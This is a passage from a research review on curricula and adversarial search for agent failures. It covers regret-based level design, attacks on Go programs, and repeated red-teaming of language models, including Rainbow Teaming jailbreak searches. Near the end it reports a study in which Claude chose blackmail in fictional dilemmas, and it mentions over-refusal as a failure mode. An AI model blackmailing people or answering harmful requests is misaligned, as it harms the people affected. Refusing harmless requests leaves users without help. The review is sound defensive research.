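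The comparison gives Genetic Curriculum one advantage, because the episodes it spent searching for failures did not count towards the budget. When Song and Schneider counted every simulator step on the lunar lander, the method started more slowly than ordinary training but reached a lower failure rate. They tuned their adversarial baselines but did not compare Genetic Curriculum with PLR or with a control trained on random levels of suitable difficulty.

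### Looking for failures before there is a task

Genetic Curriculum has to detect when the student has failed, and a regret teacher needs a reward. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) consider an agent that explores before it is given a task. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and later trains inside this model for whatever task it receives.

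Their method, WAKER, sends the agent to the environments where it estimates that the model's predictions are worst. The reason is a bound on regret. If training inside the model finds the best policy there, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every task

Regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · prediction error

The prediction error is the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, measured under the exploration policy that makes this error largest. Reducing the largest error over all environments therefore lowers an upper bound on the largest regret.

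However, the bound is very high. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it multiplies the error by 39,600, while no policy can have a regret above 100. The bound therefore only limits regret when the error is below about 0.25%. It explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee much in practice.

In control tasks where the agent saw only images, Rigter and colleagues found that WAKER produced more robust policies than several baselines, and that they coped better with environments outside the training range. WAKER worked with both curiosity-driven and random exploration. This supports the idea that a teacher can reduce later failures without measuring regret directly. However, a large prediction error is only a rough guide to later failures, since the model may be wrong about details that no later task depends on.

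### Rare levels that expose the wrong goal

The strongest case for regret concerns failures that almost never arise in random training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Their mouse, for example, runs to the corner where the cheese usually lies. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, meaning that it leads to the right behaviour on most training levels. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal there can leave the agent with less return than it should get.

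Their first theorem concerns training for average return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere, because this policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most α on average. In deployment, a larger share β of levels is distinguishing, and the policy's average return falls more than βC below the best, where C is the loss that defines a distinguishing level. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.45.

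The second theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can reach zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of minimax regret then has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its average return on any mix of levels is within ε of the best possible.

The same small ε is much harder to reach for the largest regret than for the average return, though, because the agent must avoid complete failure on even the rarest level. The theorem also assumes that the level space contains distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them.

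Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10:

- In the first game, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.
- In the second, it usually lies on a dish, and the student may learn to look for the dish.
- In the third, the mouse uses keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, so a student may learn to collect as many as it can, which wastes time when there are more keys than chests.

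Students trained by domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL were tested on 256 distinguishing levels. The teachers either calculated regret exactly with a path-finding algorithm or estimated it as the highest return ever achieved on the level minus the student's current average.

Domain randomisation taught the right goal only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. In the first game, every UED method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games even when only one in 100,000 random levels was distinguishing. As the theory predicts, the regret teachers usually chose distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling did.

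The improvement also shows up within a single maze. In the first game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Students from the more advanced methods reached the cheese in a larger share of these positions. This comparison uses one training run per method, and the main test covers only distinguishing levels, so neither shows whether the students became worse at ordinary levels.

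In the third game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. A student that keeps collecting keys rarely achieves a high return on a distinguishing level by chance, so the estimate misses much of the student's regret on those levels. Robust PLR with the same estimate was less affected, so ACCEL's edits seem to have made the problem worse.

The other failures occurred because there were too few distinguishing levels. Every method except ACCEL with exact regret stopped working once these levels became rare enough. When the generator produced none, even exact regret did not help, because the teacher had none to select and ACCEL's edits could not create any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that could create them, such as moving the cheese out of the corner. With these edits, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even though its random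 generator never produced a distinguishing level.

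## Can generated code and learned generators reach failures outside a fixed set of parameters?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew which edits ACCEL needed because they had created the mouse's problem themselves, but a designer usually doesn't know which levels are missing. Every UED teacher described so far works within settings or edits that a person chose. If those can't produce a level that exposes a failure, the student never trains on it.

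More settings would let a teacher produce more kinds of failure, but random search would find some of them very slowly. If a failure appears only when each of three settings falls in a particular tenth of its range, one random level in 1,000 exposes it, and a teacher that draws 5,000 levels per round will find it about five times per round. If the failure depends on eight settings in the same way, the teacher will find it about once in 20,000 rounds. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, list inefficient random exploration of large spaces as a critical limitation of UED. Larger environments also make learned teachers harder to train, because it is harder to tell which choice made a level difficult, as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* notes.

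### Steering a generator by regret

Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, replace random search with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in many small steps. For mazes, they train it in advance on 10 million random layouts. Left alone, it would only produce more random mazes. Their method, ADD, adds a push towards regret at every step:

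Direction of the step = direction towards a typical random maze + ω · slope of the estimated regret

The slope shows how small changes to the half-finished maze would change the student's regret. PVL and MaxMC cannot provide it, because they score a maze without showing how a different wall would alter the score. ADD therefore trains another network, the environment critic, to predict the range of returns that the student would get on a level:

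Estimated regret = average of the best predicted returns − average of all predicted returns

If the guidance worked perfectly, each level's probability would be proportional to exp(ω · regret), the same rule that NCC's teacher applies to a fixed set of levels. With ω = 10, a maze with a regret of 0.5 would appear about 55 times as often as one with a regret of 0.1. But the critic learns from the student's episodes, so the guidance, like PVL and MaxMC, tends to miss solvable mazes that the student always fails.

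After 250 million steps, ADD's students solved 85% of attempts in 12 hand-designed mazes, compared with about 72% for ACCEL and 63% for the same diffusion model without guidance. When Chung and colleagues halved ADD's training to account for the steps ACCEL spends scoring levels, the two methods tied at 72%. ADD therefore gains its advantage by wasting less simulation, and its levels may be no more useful than ACCEL's.

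On the two-legged walker, ADD had the highest return on all six test terrains. Its training terrain became easier over time because random terrain was too hard for the students. Chung and colleagues did not compare ADD with the version of ACCEL that starts from easy levels, which is the stronger version on this task. They report averages and quartiles but did not test on the worst levels. ADD also stays within the original level space, since it can only rearrange the same blocks or terrain features.

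Li and colleagues also train a teacher to generate levels, and they try to discourage relocation directly. Their teacher sees the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels and earns

Reward = total improvement − η · unevenness of the improvement

Unevenness is the standard deviation of the changes divided by their average. Suppose one training level raises two evaluation scores by 0.1 each, while another raises one score by 0.3 and lowers the other by 0.1. Both changes total 0.2, but the unevenness is 0 for the first level and about 2.8 for the second, so the teacher ranks the first level higher. The teacher still cannot detect losses on levels outside the evaluation set.

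### Levels written as code

A program can define rules and goals as well as layouts, so it can describe environments beyond the obstacle courses POET was limited to. *OMNI* (2023) used a language model to choose tasks that people would find interesting, which worked better than uniform sampling or learning progress alone. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has language models write the environments themselves, and another model judges whether each one is interesting enough to keep. This can produce tasks that no designer listed, but the interesting tasks aren't necessarily ones the student fails.

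*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* ties the generated code more closely to the student's progress. Its method, DiCode, trains an agent for the survival game Craftax in a repeating cycle:

1. It picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time, provided the student solves every existing child of that level less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability.
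2. A language model reads the parent's description and the student's success rates, then describes a new level in words.
3. The model turns the description into Python code that sets the starting situation, some of the rules and a goal.
4. The agent plays briefly in the new level, and DiCode discards any code that crashes.

The last check tests whether a level runs but not whether it can be solved, so its usefulness has to be judged from the student's later success rate. The student trains on new and stored levels and spends 20% of its steps in the ordinary game. Reaching a level's goal earns a large bonus, because otherwise the student would collect easy rewards such as food and ignore the skill the level was meant to teach.

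The table shows results on 1,024 unseen worlds after 2 billion training steps, averaged over eight runs.

| | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| Makes iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reaches the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeats a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |

Among the other methods, ordinary training without a curriculum had the best average return. PLR and SFL could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the starting equipment or rules. A student that always dies before reaching the gnomes gets no practice against them, whichever seed the teacher picks. DiCode can give the student armour and place it near the gnomes. This is good evidence that a wider space of environments can fix failures that selection within a narrow one does not.

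Generating code was not enough on its own. When DiCode's language model no longer saw the parent level or the student's results, the average return fell to 41.1. When the model could choose only goals, not the starting situation or rules, the average was 42.8. Picking parents at random lowered it only to 46.4, but success against both kinds of gnome dropped below 1%, so the average reflected little of the damage to the rarest skills. DiCode's test results are averaged over all the worlds, so they don't show how it does on the worst ones. DiCode also relies on Craftax's engine, so it can adjust the game's mechanics but cannot invent entirely new ones.

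COvolve, which stores both policies and environments as code, comes closer to measuring the worst case, but only over environments it has already generated.

### Billions of ready-made tasks

A designer can also build a very large task space in advance. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA in a 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and rules such as "when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears". The agent may have to discover hidden rules by experiment, so it gets several tries at a task and remembers earlier ones.

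The team compared three ways of choosing tasks from a sampled pool of 25 billion. The first sampled uniformly. The second kept a task only if the scores of AdA and of a policy that does nothing met certain conditions. The third was a form of robust PLR that estimated regret on the agent's last try. Both selection methods did much better than uniform sampling, and PLR did best, especially when the agent had many tries.

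That comparison uses the median score from one training run per method. The median doesn't measure how low scores fall in the worst half of the tasks, so the selection methods might have left those failures unchanged. For other parts of the system, the team also reports the 20th percentile, the score that the agent exceeds on 80% of tasks. This score rose with a larger network, a longer memory and a task pool enlarged from 200 million to 25 billion, often by more than the median did. The larger pool therefore seems to have helped with harder tasks, but the 20th percentile may not reveal complete failure on, say, 5% of tasks.

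A larger space also did not guarantee practice with every skill it contained. AdA could not solve a hand-made task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's world, so PLR would seldom have sampled one to replay.

### What carries over to language models

Many language models now learn from tasks that a program can check. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from it, so training needs tasks that the model solves only sometimes. The same attempts also provide the success rates used to calculate learnability. GRPO has no value function, so PVL, MaxMC and MNA cannot be used with it without changes.

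Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, adapt ACCEL's buffer and edits to programs that generate puzzles. A level is a group of settings, such as the number of dice and their faces, and can produce many problems. Its score is the average over recent problems of

Regret = (1 if any attempt succeeds, otherwise 0) − share of attempts that succeed

With eight attempts per problem, this score is highest on average when the model succeeds about 26% of the time, so it favours harder problems than learnability does. Like learnability, it is zero for a problem the model never solves.

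The table shows accuracy on dice problems with unseen settings after 500 updates, averaged over four runs.

| Training levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, selected by regret | 31.2% |
| Selected by regret, plus random new levels | 33.5% |
| Selected by regret, plus edited levels | 62.5% |
| Edited levels without selection by regret | 47.1% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Random additions barely helped until edits had expanded the set. Selecting by regret also appears to help, but the version without it used a different method to choose which levels to edit, and its results varied widely between runs.

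Faro and colleagues also group the test levels by difficulty, which comes closer to a worst-case test than an overall average does. The full method reached 72.6% on hard dice problems and 20.7% on extra-hard ones, where the standard baselines stayed below 5.5%. But it did not clearly improve results on the hardest decimal arithmetic levels. The groups are based on the puzzle settings, so they may not contain the levels where a particular model does worst.

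A task's success rate may also be a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) tracked 2,048 mathematics tasks while a language model trained on them for 20 passes. Among tasks with similar initial success rates, the model kept improving on some but stalled or got worse on others.

### Language models that write their own tasks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have one language model both write environments as code and learn to solve them. It also writes a hint for each environment, and the estimated regret is

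Regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

This can detect a solvable failure that most earlier scores miss. In one example, the average reward was 0 without the hint and 1 with it, whereas an impossible task would have scored 0 either way. But the model may not learn from such a task, because it trains on its attempts without the hint, and those may all fail. The hint gap makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% favours tasks that the model solves 40% to 60% of the time.

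SPADE's largest model averaged 58.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for the best baseline with fixed environments, though it did slightly worse than that baseline on one of the eight. To keep the environments varied, the designer reads documents sampled from a large collection of human text. Without them, a measure of diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04, even though the designer could still write any code.

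Targeting failures is not always the best way to create tasks. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 500 computer tasks and makes each one harder over up to 15 generations, without using the student's attempts, by lengthening the task, changing its setting or requiring a rarer skill. For each new task, a reference solution must pass and an empty one must fail, which is stronger evidence that the task is solvable than DiCode's check for crashes.

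The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached during training on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. All the methods used the same number of environments.

| How the new tasks arise | 27-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Harder versions, regardless of failures | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| New tasks based on the student's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
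| Combinations of failed tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |

Fan and colleagues argue that tasks based on failures stay too close to situations the student has already met. Their method still adapts to the student, because it moves to a harder task only after the student succeeds in more than six of eight attempts. This schedule resembles the terrain ladder for walking robots and may explain part of the gain. The benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't show whether the failure-based methods did better on any particular weakness.

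Widening the range of tasks can also do harm. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments for models that read images and text. They chose 30 that together covered all the main abilities, avoiding environments that repeated each other or pulled the network's weights in opposite directions. The table gives the smaller model's average scores in environments it had not trained on.

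| Training | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30 selected environments | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on all 200 environments raised the model's single-step score but slightly lowered its multi-step score, while training on the 30 selected environments raised both. Every method had the same computing budget, so the full set allowed less training per environment, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. The scores are averages, so even the selected set may have made the model worse in some environments.

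## What does a fresh search find after the known failures are trained away?

An agent that passes every test it once failed may have fewer weaknesses or just different ones. A fixed set of test levels cannot show which, because the remaining failures may lie between the test levels or outside the level space. A more direct test is to search for failures, train on them and search again.

### Searching twice

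The test has four steps:

1. Search for solvable levels that the agent fails, using a fixed number of episodes.
2. Train the agent on those levels, but keep a copy of the original agent.
3. Search for failures of the retrained agent with the same number of episodes, without reusing anything from the first search.
4. Run both agents several times on every level that either search found.

Step 3 should cover levels both inside and outside the training space, because training may have shifted failures to levels the teacher cannot generate.

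Suppose an agent fails 400 of 10,000 solvable levels before training and 120 afterwards. Before training, it solved 90 of those 120.

| | Solved after training | Failed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before (400) | 370 | 30 |
| Solved before (9,600) | 9,510 | 90 |

A fresh search finds 120 failures, down 70% from the original 400. The agent now passes 370 of the levels it used to fail, but it fails 90 that it used to pass. It is better overall, unless the new failures are more harmful than the old ones. A researcher who retested only the 400 known failures would find 30 remaining, a drop of 92.5%, and miss the 90 new ones.

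The number of levels searched matters as much as the number of failures found. A random search tries about 25 levels for each failure it finds before training, and about 83 afterwards. If it tried 1,000 levels each time, it would find about 40 failures before training and 12 afterwards. If the researcher instead searched until they had 40 failures each time, the improvement would show only in the number of levels tried, which would rise from about 1,000 to about 3,300.

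Step 4 is necessary because the second search may find an old failure that the first search missed. If the original agent also fails the level, training did not create or move the failure.

Counting levels can also mislead, because 90 failures might all have the same cause. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for recurring errors in language models, suggests a score that limits how much each kind of failure can contribute:

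Score = Σ min(nₖ, m)

Here nₖ is the number of failures of kind k, and m is the limit. With m = 10, 90 failures of one kind score 10, while ten failures of each of nine kinds score 90. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compares searches by the number of distinct kinds of failure they find, using the same test budget and grouping procedure for each. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) improves the software around a language-model agent. After each change, it labels tasks as still failing or regressed and checks whether each failure fits a known pattern or needs a new one.

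### A second opponent for a retrained robot

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran an early version of this test on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing old versions of its opponent for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

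The new blocker never stood up, yet it won 87% of games, compared with 48% for a normal blocker. It won by lying in positions that confused the runner. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against this blocker, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But when they trained a new blocker with the same settings, it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new blocker lay on the ground and tripped the runner, while the first had won without touching the runner. The researchers still saw some progress, because confusing the runner no longer worked.

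The second blocker also beat the original runner, so the runner could probably be tripped all along, and the first search had found a different weakness. But retraining did cause new failures elsewhere. A runner retrained only against the first blocker forgot how to beat a normal one. Even when the runner trained against both, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

One possible remedy is to train against many opponents at once. Czempin and Gleave tested this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) by measuring how long a new attacker had to train before it beat the agent. In a version of LaserTag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to beat agents trained against 80 opponents.

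That protection took about 81 times as many training steps as training the agent alone, because the 80 opponents had to be trained too. Attackers that kept training still eventually won on average. In a simpler pushing game, training with two opponents gave about as much protection as with 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows.

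### Three defences in Go

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a weak player could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In the "cyclic" attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones and fails to detect that the attacker is about to capture the ring. An amateur can easily avoid this by capturing the group inside the ring first.

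Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had begun some of its training games from positions that arise in cyclic attacks. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training in which they alternately improved the program and an attacker. The program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
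- They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's convolutional network was the cause of the weakness. This program did not train on attacks.

The table shows how new attackers did against each program. "Visits" measures how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. The compute figure for each attacker includes training any earlier attacker it started from. The last column compares this figure with the compute used to train the program.

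| Program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate | Cost in GPU-days | Share of program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
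| Cyclic positions, May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker from the rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

A fresh search found attacks that beat every defence. Only the "gift" attack was new in kind. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks were variations on the ring that differed in its shape or in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, but the programs had not learned a defence that carried over from one variation to the next.

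The new failures took more compute to find than the original ones when the program searched a lot, but not when it searched less. At 4,096 visits, the final attacker from the nine rounds had used over three times as much compute as the original attacker and won less often. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at that setting and stopped improving. At 256 visits, however, it was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit the undefended program.

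An attack's compute can rise even while it falls as a share of the compute used to train its target. By May 2024, the total compute used to attack KataGo had risen by 65%, but KataGo had trained for so much longer that the share fell slightly, from 10% to 9%. The new attack started from an earlier attacker that had already used 3,378 GPU-days, so adapting it took only about 290 more. A search from scratch gives a better idea of how hard the remaining failures are to find, while the compute needed to adapt an old attacker matters more if attackers keep what they have learned.

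In the nine rounds, each program usually beat the attackers it had trained against, and new attackers usually beat earlier programs too. Many of the weaknesses had probably been there before, as with the humanoid runner. The defence also made ordinary play worse. After nine rounds, the program lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues believe that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

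### Second searches on language models

A language model can fail by answering harmful requests. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searched for such failures by filling a grid with prompts, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. Another language model rewrote earlier prompts to fit different cells, and a new prompt replaced the one already in its cell if the new prompt drew a less safe answer.

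Samvelyan and colleagues ran this search 15 times on Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs and tested it on the 300 from the other three. The success rate of these held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

The failures look almost eliminated on the held-out prompts because those prompts came from searches for the old model's weaknesses. A new search, run for 2,000 iterations like the original, had a 58% lower success rate. This is good evidence that training had made failures harder to find. Samvelyan and colleagues do not report testing the new prompts on the original model, so some of these prompts may have exposed weaknesses it already had.

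Researchers have run longer contests between attackers and defenders. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviours. After every two updates to the attacker, the defender trains to prefer a refusal to the harmful answers it gave. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) follows 12 rounds of this process. At each update in rounds 8 to 12, the defender had moved towards refusing in all of the last 20 training examples. Yet in the last two rounds, 57% to 65% of attacks succeeded, about the same as against a defender that never trained (51% to 67%).

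Each defender update used only about 12 optimisation steps, so more training might have worked better. The attacker also carried over what it had learned, so its search was a continuing one rather than a fresh one. That search narrowed over time. Among the successful attacks used for training, the share that relied on one style of framing rose from 16% in round 1 to 56% in round 6. A narrowing search could find few failures after a defence because it no longer tried other kinds of attack.

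*CHASE* (2026) trained both the attacker and the defender for three rounds. The defender's gain per round shrank from 23 to 10 percentage points, while the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%. However, the attacker's successful attacks became much less convincing, with their average rating falling from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.83 and then 2.38. The paper interprets the shrinking gains as a sign that the contest is converging, but three rounds are too few to tell.

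A defender could also avoid harmful answers by refusing every request, which would be another kind of failure. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) guards against this by mixing harmless requests into training and rewarding the defender for answering them helpfully. A second search should therefore look for both harmful requests the model still answers and harmless ones it now refuses.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

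Search and training can also be too similar. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's model Claude can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They generated thousands of dilemmas like these and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did not take the unethical option.

This training lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test dilemmas from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But misbehaviour did not fall on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes the test worse at detecting a problem that remains.

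Training on data less similar to the test worked better. In this data, a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude never faces the dilemma itself. This training matched the best result on the test dilemmas with one twenty-eighth as much data, and did best on the audits for overall misbehaviour. Released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

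Training seems to have fixed the failures near the test and left others in place, so these results do not show that failures moved. The audits also cover only a finite set of situations. In separate work on automated repairs for ten alignment failures, Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for real misbehaviour. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks, so a search straight after a repair may be too early to find failures that return.

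### Would level curricula pass the test?

None of the main UED papers, from PAIRED to the 2026 quadruped benchmark, reports a fresh search for failures after the known ones were trained away. Jiang and colleagues judged robust PLR by how well its students did on unfamiliar tasks. Gilewicz and colleagues tested on new random levels and held-out terrain, and on flat ground to check that learning to cross obstacles had not made ordinary walking worse. These tests can reveal new failures, but they do not search for them. A UED teacher searches in every round, but its level buffer or network carries over from earlier rounds, so it may keep missing the same failures.

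The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), in which Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker to push a simulated four-legged walking robot with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. The first attacker could push sideways in only one direction. It always made the robot fall, while four standard tests with random or constant pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. After the robot had trained against these attacks, a new attacker that could push sideways in both directions succeeded again, mainly by pushing in the direction missing from training. This shows why a second search should go beyond the training range, although the original robot might have been just as vulnerable to pushes in that direction.

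The result was different for a much stronger controller, from a winning entry in an underground robotics competition. The attacker could combine misleading commands, errors of up to 3° in the robot's tilt readings, and small forces on its feet. Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller with a 5% chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. A newly trained attacker could not make it fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5°. The retrained controller followed commands about as well as before on four kinds of terrain, so there was no sign of new failures in ordinary walking.

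This is the best result for reduction, but it depends on the strength of the second attacker. Shi and colleagues note that each attacker usually settles on a single strategy. By changing an attacker's rewards, they could also make it find overloaded motors or collisions between the robot's own body parts. Failed attempts by several attackers with different starting points and rewards would provide stronger evidence than one failed attempt.

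The *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeated rounds of testing a robot on garments, collecting data on its most frequent failures and retraining it. The robot's success rate rose from 0% to 75% by the fourth iteration. In the last step, success rose from 50% to 75% while average progress through the task barely changed, from 80.5% to 81.4%, which suggests retraining fixed failures near the end of the task. Total failures fell, but these figures don't show how many of the remaining ones were new.

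The Go results may be too pessimistic for level curricula. A Go opponent can respond to every move, while most UED levels are fixed before the episode begins, which gives a search less freedom. In the pushing game, Czempin and Gleave's attackers succeeded only after the researchers added a channel for the players to send each other meaningless signals. The attacks failed with fewer than 25 possible signals and succeeded with 50 or more. Terrain defined by eight numbers may be harder to exploit than Go, but mazes and environments written as code leave much more room for unexpected failures.

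The language-model results may be too optimistic, because a model can fix many harmful answers at once by learning one general response, refusing. A walking robot has no such shortcut. Standing still may prevent falls, but it does not get the robot across the terrain.

A second search could also test whether a trained student stays within the regret limit that Beukman and colleagues describe. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the search finds a level where the student's regret is 0.8, then the student's largest regret is at least 0.8, whatever the teacher estimated.

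In the quadruped benchmark, a fresh search as long as ten training rounds would add only 2.5% to 8% to the length of a run, and running it on both an early checkpoint and the final student would double that. Checking whether the terrains it finds are solvable would be harder, because researchers would have to try other controllers on each one.
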